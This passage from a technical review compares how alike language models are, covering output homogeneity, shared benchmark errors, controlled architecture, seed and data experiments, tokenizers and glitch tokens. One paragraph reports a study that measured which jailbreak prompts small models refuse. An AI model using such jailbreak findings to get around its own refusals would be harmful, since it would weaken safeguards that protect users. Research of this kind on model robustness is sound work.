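A request for a slogan or a metaphor has no correct answer, so researchers compare the models' responses directly. They usually convert each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is close to 1 when two responses have the same meaning.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and tested more than 70 models. In the main experiment, each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all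 the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected mainly to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was pairs of answers to different requests. Such pairs typically score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the earlier study's threshold for convergence.

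The effect is smaller once the objection is taken into account, but it remains. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, and the rest were spread over many other images, so the models favoured one idea but did not split into two groups. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Jiang and colleagues, in a revised version of their paper, describe two "visually prominent regions" in a projection of the data and call the comparison with unrelated requests only a reference for the scale.

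Neither study asked people to answer the same requests, which would show how similar independent writers are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 390 prompts in 13 languages, using volunteers' answers from a public collection, about three per prompt. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

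The gap of 0.093 is smaller than the original figures might suggest, but it is hard to attribute to the shared topic, since people answered the same prompts. It could partly reflect length, because the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues checked for an effect of length only when they compared a model with itself. They also used only open-weight models, and the smallest ones looked varied in some languages because their text was incoherent.

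Models may have become more alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 requests from the Hivemind study and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe. The average distance (1 minus the similarity) between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Hivemind requests. The distance fell in all 1,000 samples in which the researchers varied the choice of models from each company.

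Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model and request and did not compare the models with people. In Davey and colleagues' study, the smallest models looked more varied because they made more errors. If the same is true of weaker models in general, some of the fall in variety since 2023 may come from models making fewer errors rather than from a loss of ideas.

### Similar content, different manner

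Embeddings mostly don't capture how a text is written. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and no significant correlation with the form ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with the meaning ratings to 0.61.

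Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, length, lists, and the phrases that begin and end an answer. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models to the same request, D_intra is the distance between answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between random answers. If N is 1, switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again. For embeddings, the three distances are 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895, which gives an N of about 0.91. For opening phrases N is only about 0.11, so models differ in how they start an answer almost as much as random answers do. Word-for-word overlap is in between.

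They also followed five families of open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), taking one model per family from each year. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between families changed in different directions:

| What Qiu and colleagues compared | Change in distance between families, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
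| Word sequences in common | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length of answer | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The first row matches Patel and colleagues' result. The other rows show that models have become more distinct in vocabulary and in habits such as how they end an answer, while the overlap in wording has hardly changed. Each model's answers have also become more alike, with the distance between them falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. This pattern could arise if each lab trains its own style into its model more firmly every year, but the models also changed in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause.

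Different stages of post-training may produce both trends. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 to 0.172 and then to 0.164, so most of the convergence in meaning came during DPO, the preference training stage. Many of the differences in form became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. In later stages, differences in headings and in opening and closing phrases kept growing, while differences in the use of lists shrank. The Allen Institute made both models and may have used similar preference data for them, so models from rival labs might converge less during preference training.

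Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended requests, then checked whether models that gave similar answers also made the same errors on benchmarks. Pairs whose answers were most similar in meaning shared about as many errors as the least similar pairs (0.141 and 0.139 on their scale). They also compared the answers using a file-compression program, which shortens two texts more when they contain the same sequences of characters, and corrected for how often each character occurs. On this measure, shared errors were 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similar phrasing may therefore be a better clue to shared errors than similar meaning, perhaps because phrasing and errors both come from the same training text.

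### Causes and missing models

Spiro suggests that models make the same mistakes because their training text overlaps, because training on human feedback pushes them toward similar habits, or because they are all transformers. Jiang and colleagues add that labs may train on text generated by one another's models. Existing comparisons can't separate these explanations, because most of the models in them share all of these features to some degree. Kim and colleagues' regression has the same problem, since many of the models with a common architecture also started from the same weights. To separate the effects of training data and architecture, researchers need pairs of models that differ in only one of the two, and leaderboards contain few such pairs.

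Most of the samples also leave out the strongest closed models. Goel and colleagues' trend and Davey and colleagues' comparison with people are based entirely on open-weight models. The best closed models in Kim and colleagues' data were from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues needed at least 30 answers per request from each model, which made large closed models too expensive, so they used small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Tieman and Markou tested the models closest to the frontier, but they don't report whether stronger models share more errors.

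Very accurate models are also harder to compare. A model with 98% accuracy misses only 20 questions on a test of 1,000. If the answer key is wrong on ten questions and two such models answer all ten correctly, the test will record ten identical mistakes, half of each model's total, even if they share no real errors.

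## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Models on a leaderboard usually differ in several ways at once, so to find out what one ingredient does, researchers have to compare models that differ in that ingredient and as little else as possible. There is a mathematical reason to expect architecture to matter little in such comparisons, although real models only partly meet its conditions.

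### Why architecture might matter little

In pretraining, a model lowers its loss only by predicting the next token better. The average loss of a model q on a given kind of text has two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

Here p(y) is the true probability that token y comes next, q(y) is the model's estimate, and both parts are averages over all contexts. The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is and is the same for every model. The KL divergence is the extra loss from imperfect estimates. It is zero only if q equals p, so two networks with completely different designs would make identical predictions if both reached the minimum.

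Real models don't reach it, but Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two models can be if both come close:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)| ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 ).

The total variation distance (TV) between two predictions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If one model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. Suppose two models each have a loss 0.02 nats per token above the minimum on the same data (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Each model's predictions are then at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1 from the true probabilities on average, so the two models' predictions are at most 0.2 from each other on average, whatever their architectures.

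Nobody knows the minimum loss. For recent English web pages, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates it at between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte of text. The upper figure is the loss of DeepSeek V4-Pro, since the minimum can't be higher than a loss that some model has already reached. The largest model in Delphi, a family from the open research project Marin, has 9.7 billion parameters and a loss of 0.446 nats per byte. At about 4.9 bytes per token, that is 0.55 to 0.92 nats per token above the minimum. Even with the lower figure, the inequality only limits the total variation between two such models to 1.05, which rules out nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

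An average can also hide strong disagreement on a few tokens. If the whole 0.02 nats falls on one token in twenty, the divergence there is 0.4 nats, and two models may be 0.89 apart on those tokens. The divergence also adds up over a text. After 100 tokens it reaches 2 nats, and the bound no longer limits how much the texts written by two models can differ.

The argument also assumes that both models learn from the same data. If two labs' corpora have different true probabilities, the distance between those probabilities adds to the bound. Post-training replaces the goal of matching p with rewards for answers that people prefer or a program accepts, however rare those answers are in the training text. The argument therefore applies best to large base models trained on a common corpus.

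### Two Falcon models

Goel and colleagues looked for an effect of architecture in finished models. They used the Falcon3 series from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which includes both a transformer and a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have similar accuracy, using CAPA, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

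| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcon models are the most alike, despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning.

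The same numbers can also be read differently. The Mamba model is less like Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer is, with a CAPA less than half as high in all four comparisons. Someone who wanted a second model to catch Llama's errors would have done better with the Mamba model than with the Falcon transformer.

Both readings are partly right, because the maker matters more before instruction tuning and the architecture matters more after it. In the table, having the same maker adds about 0.05 to the Mamba model's similarity both before and after tuning (for example, 0.062 against 0.017). Having the same architecture as Llama or Mistral adds only 0.01 to 0.03 among base models but about 0.10 among tuned ones.

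Fine-tuning seems unlikely to have made architecture matter more. It is more likely that the Falcon transformer's fine-tuning resembled Meta's and Mistral's more than the Mamba model's did. Models from the same maker may also have different pretraining data. The comparison includes only one Mamba model, has no error margins, and has base-model values that are all close to zero, so it can't settle how much architecture matters.

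### Different designs on the same data

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, controlled for training data by training the models themselves. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network), each with between 130 and 169 million parameters, using six seeds per architecture. All 18 models used the same tokenizer, and for each seed they trained the three architectures on the same text in the same order.

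The three architectures learned in the same sequence. At first, a model's probability for a word mostly followed how common the word is. Then it followed how often the word comes after the one before it, then after the previous two words, and so on up to the previous four. Larger transformers, trained on a different corpus and with up to 12 billion parameters, went through the same stages. Word frequency, the frequency of these short phrases and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

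From step 80 of 4,000, the correlation between any two models' log-probabilities was at least 0.93, even if their architectures differed. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because every competent model assigns high probability to "the" and low probability to rare names, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out that two models that predict from word frequencies alone could correlate almost perfectly even if one is much more confident than the other. The models also trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the result is much better evidence about how language models begin to learn than about how they end up.

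The Allen Institute made a larger comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model that is largely the same as OLMo 3 7B but replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid scored higher on standard tests after pretraining and mid-training. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, then compared the two models' losses on every token of the same books, news, scientific papers, Python code and web pages.

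On content words such as nouns and verbs, the hybrid's advantage was 0.0384 nats, or about 4% more probability on the right word. On function words such as "of" and "the", it was 0.0238 nats. The advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase. These patterns fit the theory, since attention can copy from any earlier position, whereas a recurrent layer keeps a summary that it updates with each token. In artificial tests with a gap of up to 1,024 tokens, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing an open bracket.

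Architecture therefore changes, at least slightly, which tokens a model predicts well. But Li and Merrill compared only one model of each design, and a difference in loss doesn't measure how often the two models fail on the same token. Two runs of OLMo 3 7B with different seeds would also differ on individual tokens, probably most on content words too.

On ArchSpace, Wang and colleagues compared two designs that differ more from each other. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5's and OLMo 3's architectures on the same 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long documents.

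| | Qwen3.5 design | OLMo 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after pretraining (nats per token) | 2.4878 | 2.5374 |
| General test score after pretraining | 27.9 | 26.2 |
| General test score after long documents | 46.3 | 40.5 |
| Finding information in 64,000 tokens (RULER), after pretraining | 17.5 | 2.7 |
| The same test after long documents | 57.0 | 36.1 |

The gap on long texts is easy to explain, because three out of four layers in the OLMo 3 design attend only to nearby tokens. The other gaps are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and batch size only for the Qwen3.5 design, then reused those settings for the OLMo 3 design, which also used about 16% less computation. In the Qwen3.5 search, the choice of settings alone moved the loss by 0.024 nats, half the gap between the designs. Wang and colleagues therefore don't say which design is better.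 They also don't report whether the two models missed the same questions, but others could check using the platform's shared data and published checkpoints.

### Changing only the seed

A comparison of architectures needs a baseline for how much two models differ when only the random seed changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) provided one for small models. They trained five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, nine more times each, with sizes ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most runs followed a very similar course, with a few outliers.

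Fehlauer and colleagues used five runs of each size to measure how far apart the predictions were. They calculated the KL divergence between two seeds on 4,662 tokens of text and followed it through training:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| up to 16 | every token about equally likely | hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | common words, whatever the context | falls sharply |
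| 256 to 2,000 | words that depend on the context | rises sharply |
| after 2,000 | the same, with better use of earlier text | falls slowly |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models' losses kept falling while their predictions moved apart. Each run approached the true probabilities in a different way. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which sets only an upper limit on the distance between two models.

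Larger models came back together faster in the last stage, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs disagreed more after training than before it. An untrained model gives every word nearly the same probability, so two untrained models agree on rare words only because neither has learned anything about them. The runs also disagreed more on content words than on function words.

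Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended this to larger models. They measure disagreement by how much combining the predictions of many runs would lower the loss. For three Delphi runs with 9.7 billion parameters, the reduction was 0.0108 nats per byte. This equals the average KL divergence between the combined prediction and each run's own, so Pinsker's inequality now gives a useful limit of 0.33 on the average distance between two of these runs.

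Most of the error is common to all the runs, so combining a very large number of them would remove only 9 to 14% of the loss above the estimated minimum. The runs share an architecture, a size and a corpus, and a model too small for its task will fall short in much the same way under any seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out Pythia runs with unusually high loss (four of the ten smallest models), so the true variation between seeds is somewhat larger.

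Disagreement between runs shrinks slowly as models grow. In the public families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, a model ten times larger had 24 to 37% less disagreement. This is partly because runs come to agree quickly on easy tokens and only slowly on hard ones.

Benchmark scores are less consistent. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It still varied when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. By contrast, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found almost no variation in average scores across three runs of a model of similar size. The averages over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, although scores on single tests differed by up to 1.7 points.

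The two results may not conflict, because the three runs shared the first 90% of training and read different text only in the last 10%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement remains when runs share the start of training, using models that read text one byte at a time. Their fitted formula predicts that runs that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully separate runs, and that runs that split after 90% of training disagree about 82% less. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the latest split in the experiments came after 62.5% of training. Three runs from one late checkpoint are therefore a poor guide to how a run with a new seed would turn out.

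Seed effects also make ArchSpace's result less certain. A gap of 1.7 points between two designs after pretraining could be partly luck if each had only one run at its final settings.

### Changing the data

*DataDecide* (2025) describes the largest public set of models that differ in their training data. It covers 25 corpora, including Dolma, the DCLM dataset and a cleaned web collection called C4, as well as versions with different filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates. For each corpus, the project trained models of up to 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on as many as 100 billion tokens. The project aimed to find out whether small models can be used to predict which corpus will be best for a larger one. Its more than 30,000 checkpoints also let researchers compare the effects of different data while keeping almost everything else fixed.

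Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested some of the DataDecide models on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen the text. At the largest size, models trained on C4 had a loss of 0.510 nats per byte and those trained on Dolma had a loss of 0.505. Roughly doubling model size lowered the loss by about 0.037 for either dataset. Models with similar losses can still make different predictions, so disagreement between models is a better test of similarity. A single line fits both the disagreement between seeds and the disagreement between training recipes, with an uncertainty of 1.5%. This suggests that changing the DataDecide recipe makes two models differ hardly more than changing the seed does.

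Refusals follow a similar pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that which prompts a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. The correlation between two models' refusals was 0.984 when they shared a pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from different runs, and 0.779 when their data recipes also differed.

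These results seem to contradict the usual view that data distinguishes one lab's model from another's, but DataDecide's corpora are mostly variations on English web text, and some contain parts of others. Two labs with different books, licensed archives, code and machine-written text may be further apart than C4 and Dolma are. On chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs, which some of the models had rarely met in training, disagreement between seeds was up to several times higher than on web pages. If labs' corpora differ most in specialised material, tests on ordinary prose are the least likely to show the effect.

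Comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 is less controlled but perhaps more realistic. The two generations differ in training data, training procedure and some details of architecture. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired base models of similar size from each generation and fitted their disagreement as they had for seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the Qwen pairs' disagreement was 0.029 nats per byte, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for pairs that differed only in seed. By the fitted lines, the gap between Qwen pairs and seed pairs grows with size, and at 10 billion parameters the Qwen pairs disagree about 40% more than the Delphi seeds do.

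Some of that growth may come from differences between the two families, since Qwen and Delphi models had very different amounts of training. Both Qwen generations also come from one company, which may have reused much of its corpus. Comparing models from two rival labs would better test what separates the labs, but it would no longer show which ingredient was responsible.

### How small the models are

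Nearly all of these experiments use models much smaller than frontier models. The new Pythia runs stop at 410 million parameters and DataDecide at about 1 billion. OLMo 3 and its hybrid, the closest comparison of architectures at larger scale, have 7 billion each. The Delphi runs reach 9.7 billion parameters but use at most 160 billion training tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues include one pair with 671 billion parameters each, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, but those models share their early training, which removes much of the disagreement that separate runs would show.

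Small models also fail for different reasons than large ones. After pretraining, both ArchSpace models scored 25 to 29% on multiple-choice questions, at or just above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 2 to 3% on mathematics. An experiment at that size can't show whether two designs would fail on the same hard problems, because both models fail on nearly every problem.

Cost is the main obstacle. Repeating the larger OLMo 3 run with a new seed would cost about $2.75 million more and probably produce a model no better than the first. Searching for good settings takes a lot of computation even at small scale. Wang and colleagues used more than ten times as much computation on their search as on one complete run of the Qwen3.5 design.

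If the trends in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' public models continued to a trillion parameters, disagreement between two runs would fall to between 25% and 44% of its level at 1 billion. A trillion parameters is a hundred times the size of the largest models in their seed comparisons. Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning after pretraining, which these experiments leave out.

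## Tokenizers and failures specific to one model

A lab fixes its tokenizer before training, so researchers can change it and leave the rest of the recipe alone. Labs still use visibly different tokenizers. Two companies that train similar networks on similar web pages may split the same sentence into different tokens, and a model may fail on a token that its rivals' tokenizers never produce.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

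Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. The algorithm starts from single symbols and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text. Suppose the sample has only three words, "ban", "banana" and "bandana". The pair a and n occurs five times, more than any other, so "an" becomes a token. Then b stands before "an" three times, which gives "ban", and "an" stands before a twice, which gives "ana". The words now read

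ban

ban | ana

ban | d | ana

or six tokens for 16 letters. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text. It cuts "cabana" into c | a | ban | a, because the merge that makes "ban" comes first and uses up letters that "ana" would need.

Real tokenizers usually start from the 256 byte values, so they can encode any text, and keep merging tokens until they reach the lab's chosen vocabulary size. They also split the text into words, numbers and punctuation first, and most never merge across those splits.

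In the example, the token "an" stays in the vocabulary although the sample no longer contains it, because every "an" has become part of "ban" or "ana". Large vocabularies contain many tokens like this.

### The same text in two vocabularies

Meta's Llama 3.2 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, while Alibaba's Qwen3 treats each digit as a token. The number 8245136907 is therefore four tokens in Llama (824 | 513 | 690 | 7) and ten in Qwen.

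Tokenizers can also differ in how they split misspelled words in other languages. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) written with the space one letter too late, as "güns ayısı". Llama 3.2 splits this into gü | ns | ay | ısı, which breaks up "gün", the word for "day". Google's older mBERT keeps that word whole, splitting the phrase into gün | s | ay | ısı.

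They also counted tokens per word on parallel texts. Based on their averages, a 20-word sentence in Turkish takes about 48 tokens in Llama 3.2 and 52 in Qwen3. In Farsi it takes 39 and 49, and in Chinese 30 and 24. In English both take about 25. Qwen's vocabulary evidently suits Chinese better, and Llama's suits Farsi better.

The vocabulary sizes in the table come from *TokSuite* and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty tokens. The digit rules come from *TokSuite* and apply to the model named in the last column.

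| Developer | Model | Vocabulary | How it cuts numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 200,000 | groups of three (GPT-4o) |
| Google | Gemma 4 | 262,144 | single digits (Gemma 2) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | 248,320 | single digits (Qwen3) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | groups of three (Llama 3.2) |
| Mistral | Tekken tokenizer | 130,000 | single digits (Tekken) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | not listed |
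| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | not listed |

Labs sometimes start from another lab's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that Llama 3 added 28,000 tokens to OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, and that Alibaba extended the same vocabulary to more than 150,000 tokens. Anthropic is missing from the table because the only tokenizer Land and Bartolo found for its models was for Claude 2. According to a vendor's blog post, *Claude's New AI Has a Secret Tax*, Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026 with an updated tokenizer that can produce substantially more tokens from the same prompt.

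### Glitch tokens

Labs usually build a model's vocabulary from a smaller sample of text than they use to train the model. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, it becomes a glitch token, whose meaning the model never learns. One famous example is SolidGoldMagikarp, from GPT-2's vocabulary, which contains many fragments of usernames.

Land and Bartolo found such tokens by looking at the model's weights. Weight decay shrinks a token's input vector at every step, and only training on text that contains the token can counteract this. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, a vector that receives no other updates shrinks to 7% of its original length after 100,000 steps. An unusually short vector therefore suggests that the token was rarely seen in training.

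Some models use one table of vectors for both reading and writing tokens, and there the length is a poorer guide. For these models Land and Bartolo took tokens that they knew to be unused, averaged their vectors to get u, and calculated for every other token vector e

C = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

A value near 0 means that e points the same way as the unused tokens. The next step was to prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. A token was confirmed as faulty if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. A test of all 49,575 eligible tokens in the Allen Institute's OLMo v1.7 found 191 faulty ones, and testing only the top 2% found 175 of them.

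"Fishing for Magikarp" found glitch tokens in every model tested, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The number depended on the training text as much as on the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B, with a tokenizer built from its own training data, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo v1.7 reused that tokenizer with different data and had 178. Likewise, SolidGoldMagikarp was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in the GPT-2 models tested.

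A borrowed vocabulary can also give several labs' models the same fault. The string "ForCanBeConverted" is a glitch token in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Stability AI's StableLM2, whose vocabularies all started from OpenAI's. OpenAI's own models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from that vocabulary. These shared faults make the models' errors more alike, and they can help trace a closed model's origin. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supports other indications that Mistral derived it from Llama 2 70B.

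### Which models still fail

Tang and colleagues tested every token of ten open models in October 2026. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it letter by letter and count its characters, and called the token faulty if the model failed any of the three tests. By this broad definition, Qwen3.8-27B failed on 11.9% of its vocabulary, GLM-4.7-Flash on 13.2% and Gemma 4 31B on 13.8%. These rates aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, which cover only tokens that a model can hardly produce. The models failed only the counting test on between 15 and 29% of the faulty tokens.

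Spelling and counting letters are hard for a model because it receives each token as a number, not as letters. If "banana" is split into ban | ana, the model can count the a's only if it has learned from other text that the first token contains one and the second contains two. Larger models learn more of this. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have identical vocabularies, but the 70B model failed on 28% fewer tokens. Tang and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and a model that can spell a word out before answering would probably do better.

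Their repair experiment is the best evidence that the way text is split into tokens causes many of these failures. They replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the replacement by trial, without changing the models' parameters. This fixed 85.1% of the faults on average. In one example, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token.

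The evidence for the newest closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues mention GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as current models with glitch tokens, but their source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about endless repetition. Their source for Claude is a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, about Claude's odd replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks Claude treats this as an unfinished prompt and continues it, which would have nothing to do with the tokenizer.

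### Numbers cut from the left

Grouping digits saves tokens but can make arithmetic harder. Take 5678 + 4567 = 10245. Cut from the left, it becomes

567 | 8 + 456 | 7 = 102 | 45.

The first group of each addend covers the thousands, hundreds and tens, while the first group of the answer covers the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds. The model can't simply add the groups. Cut from the right, the sum is

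5 | 678 + 4 | 567 = 10 | 245,

and the groups line up. The last two add up to 1245, which gives 245 and a carry of 1, and 5 + 4 + 1 = 10.

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of measurements for comparing tokenizers, cites a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in which changing only how digits were split changed accuracy on mathematics tasks by about 20%. Meister scores tokenizers by how well their splits match groups of three digits counted from the right. For a seven-digit number, the ideal splits come after the first and fourth digits. A tokenizer that groups from the left splits after the third and sixth digits and scores 0. One that separates every digit makes both ideal splits and four others, so its precision is 2/6, its recall is 1, and its combined score is 0.5.

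In her experiments, tokenizers with better digit scores had lower loss on code but did worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. Digit handling is unlikely to be the reason for the worse grammar scores. Five of her tokenizers used a different algorithm, Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes tokens. All five separated every digit, and they had some of the best grammar scores. Removing one of them from the analysis made the link between digit and grammar scores statistically insignificant.

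None of these results measures how often a 2026 frontier model gets a sum wrong because of its tokenizer. A model that works in steps can write the digits out separately, or run a program, before answering.

### Many tokenizers, one network

Meister's paper covers 46 tokenizer configurations, but she released many more models than it describes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) analyses the largest comparable group of these models, in which 24-layer networks were trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. The vocabularies ranged from 64,000 to 200,000 tokens, which changed the number of parameters (0.98 to 1.60 billion) and the number of tokens in the documents (9.0 to 10.5 billion), so the tokenizer wasn't quite the only difference.

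Some configurations were run twice, which gives an estimate of how much a score varies by chance alone, much as it does between seeds. The table's second column gives the spread of scores across tokenizers divided by this noise. The third gives the inverse of that ratio, squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that chance alone would produce.

| Test | Spread across tokenizers ÷ noise | Variation due to chance | Correlation with bits-per-byte |
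|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English grammar) | 2.4 | 17% | +0.02 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.6 | 39% | −0.28 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4 | 51% | −0.30 |
| MBPP (programming) | 1.2 | 69% | −0.22 |

On two of the four tests, at least half of the apparent difference between tokenizers may be due to chance. The models are small and had little training, and low scores are noisy, so a larger network might show clearer differences or smaller ones.

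Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a well-known tokenizer, on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens shared by several models had the same starting vector in each. They then tested the models on easy questions, such as the capital of France, and on versions to which native speakers had added typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters or different spacing by hand. They measured the fraction of accuracy lost, so a fall from 90% to 72% counts as 0.20.

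The big developers' tokenizers were about equally robust. The average loss was 0.24 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 0.26 with those of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and 0.27 with Mistral's Tekken. TokenMonster, an unusual design with only 32,000 tokens and an English vocabulary, was the most robust, at 0.17. But its model was also the weakest on the unaltered questions, with 76% correct compared with 88% for the model using Qwen3's tokenizer, so by a rough calculation the two models get about the same number of altered questions right.

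The differences between tokenizers were much larger for some kinds of altered text. On text in decorative Unicode characters, the models lost more than half of their accuracy on average, but the model with Facebook's XGLM tokenizer lost only 0.11. That tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones, which also means the model can't write them. On scientific notation and diagrams, the loss ranged from 0.10 with TokenMonster to 0.43 with Tekken. Increasing model size helped little. Models with Llama's tokenizer lost 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at 1 billion and 0.22 at 7 billion.

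### Why bits-per-byte favours some tokenizers

Loss per token is no use for comparing models with different tokenizers, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Researchers therefore divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for everyone:

bits-per-byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits of loss per token).

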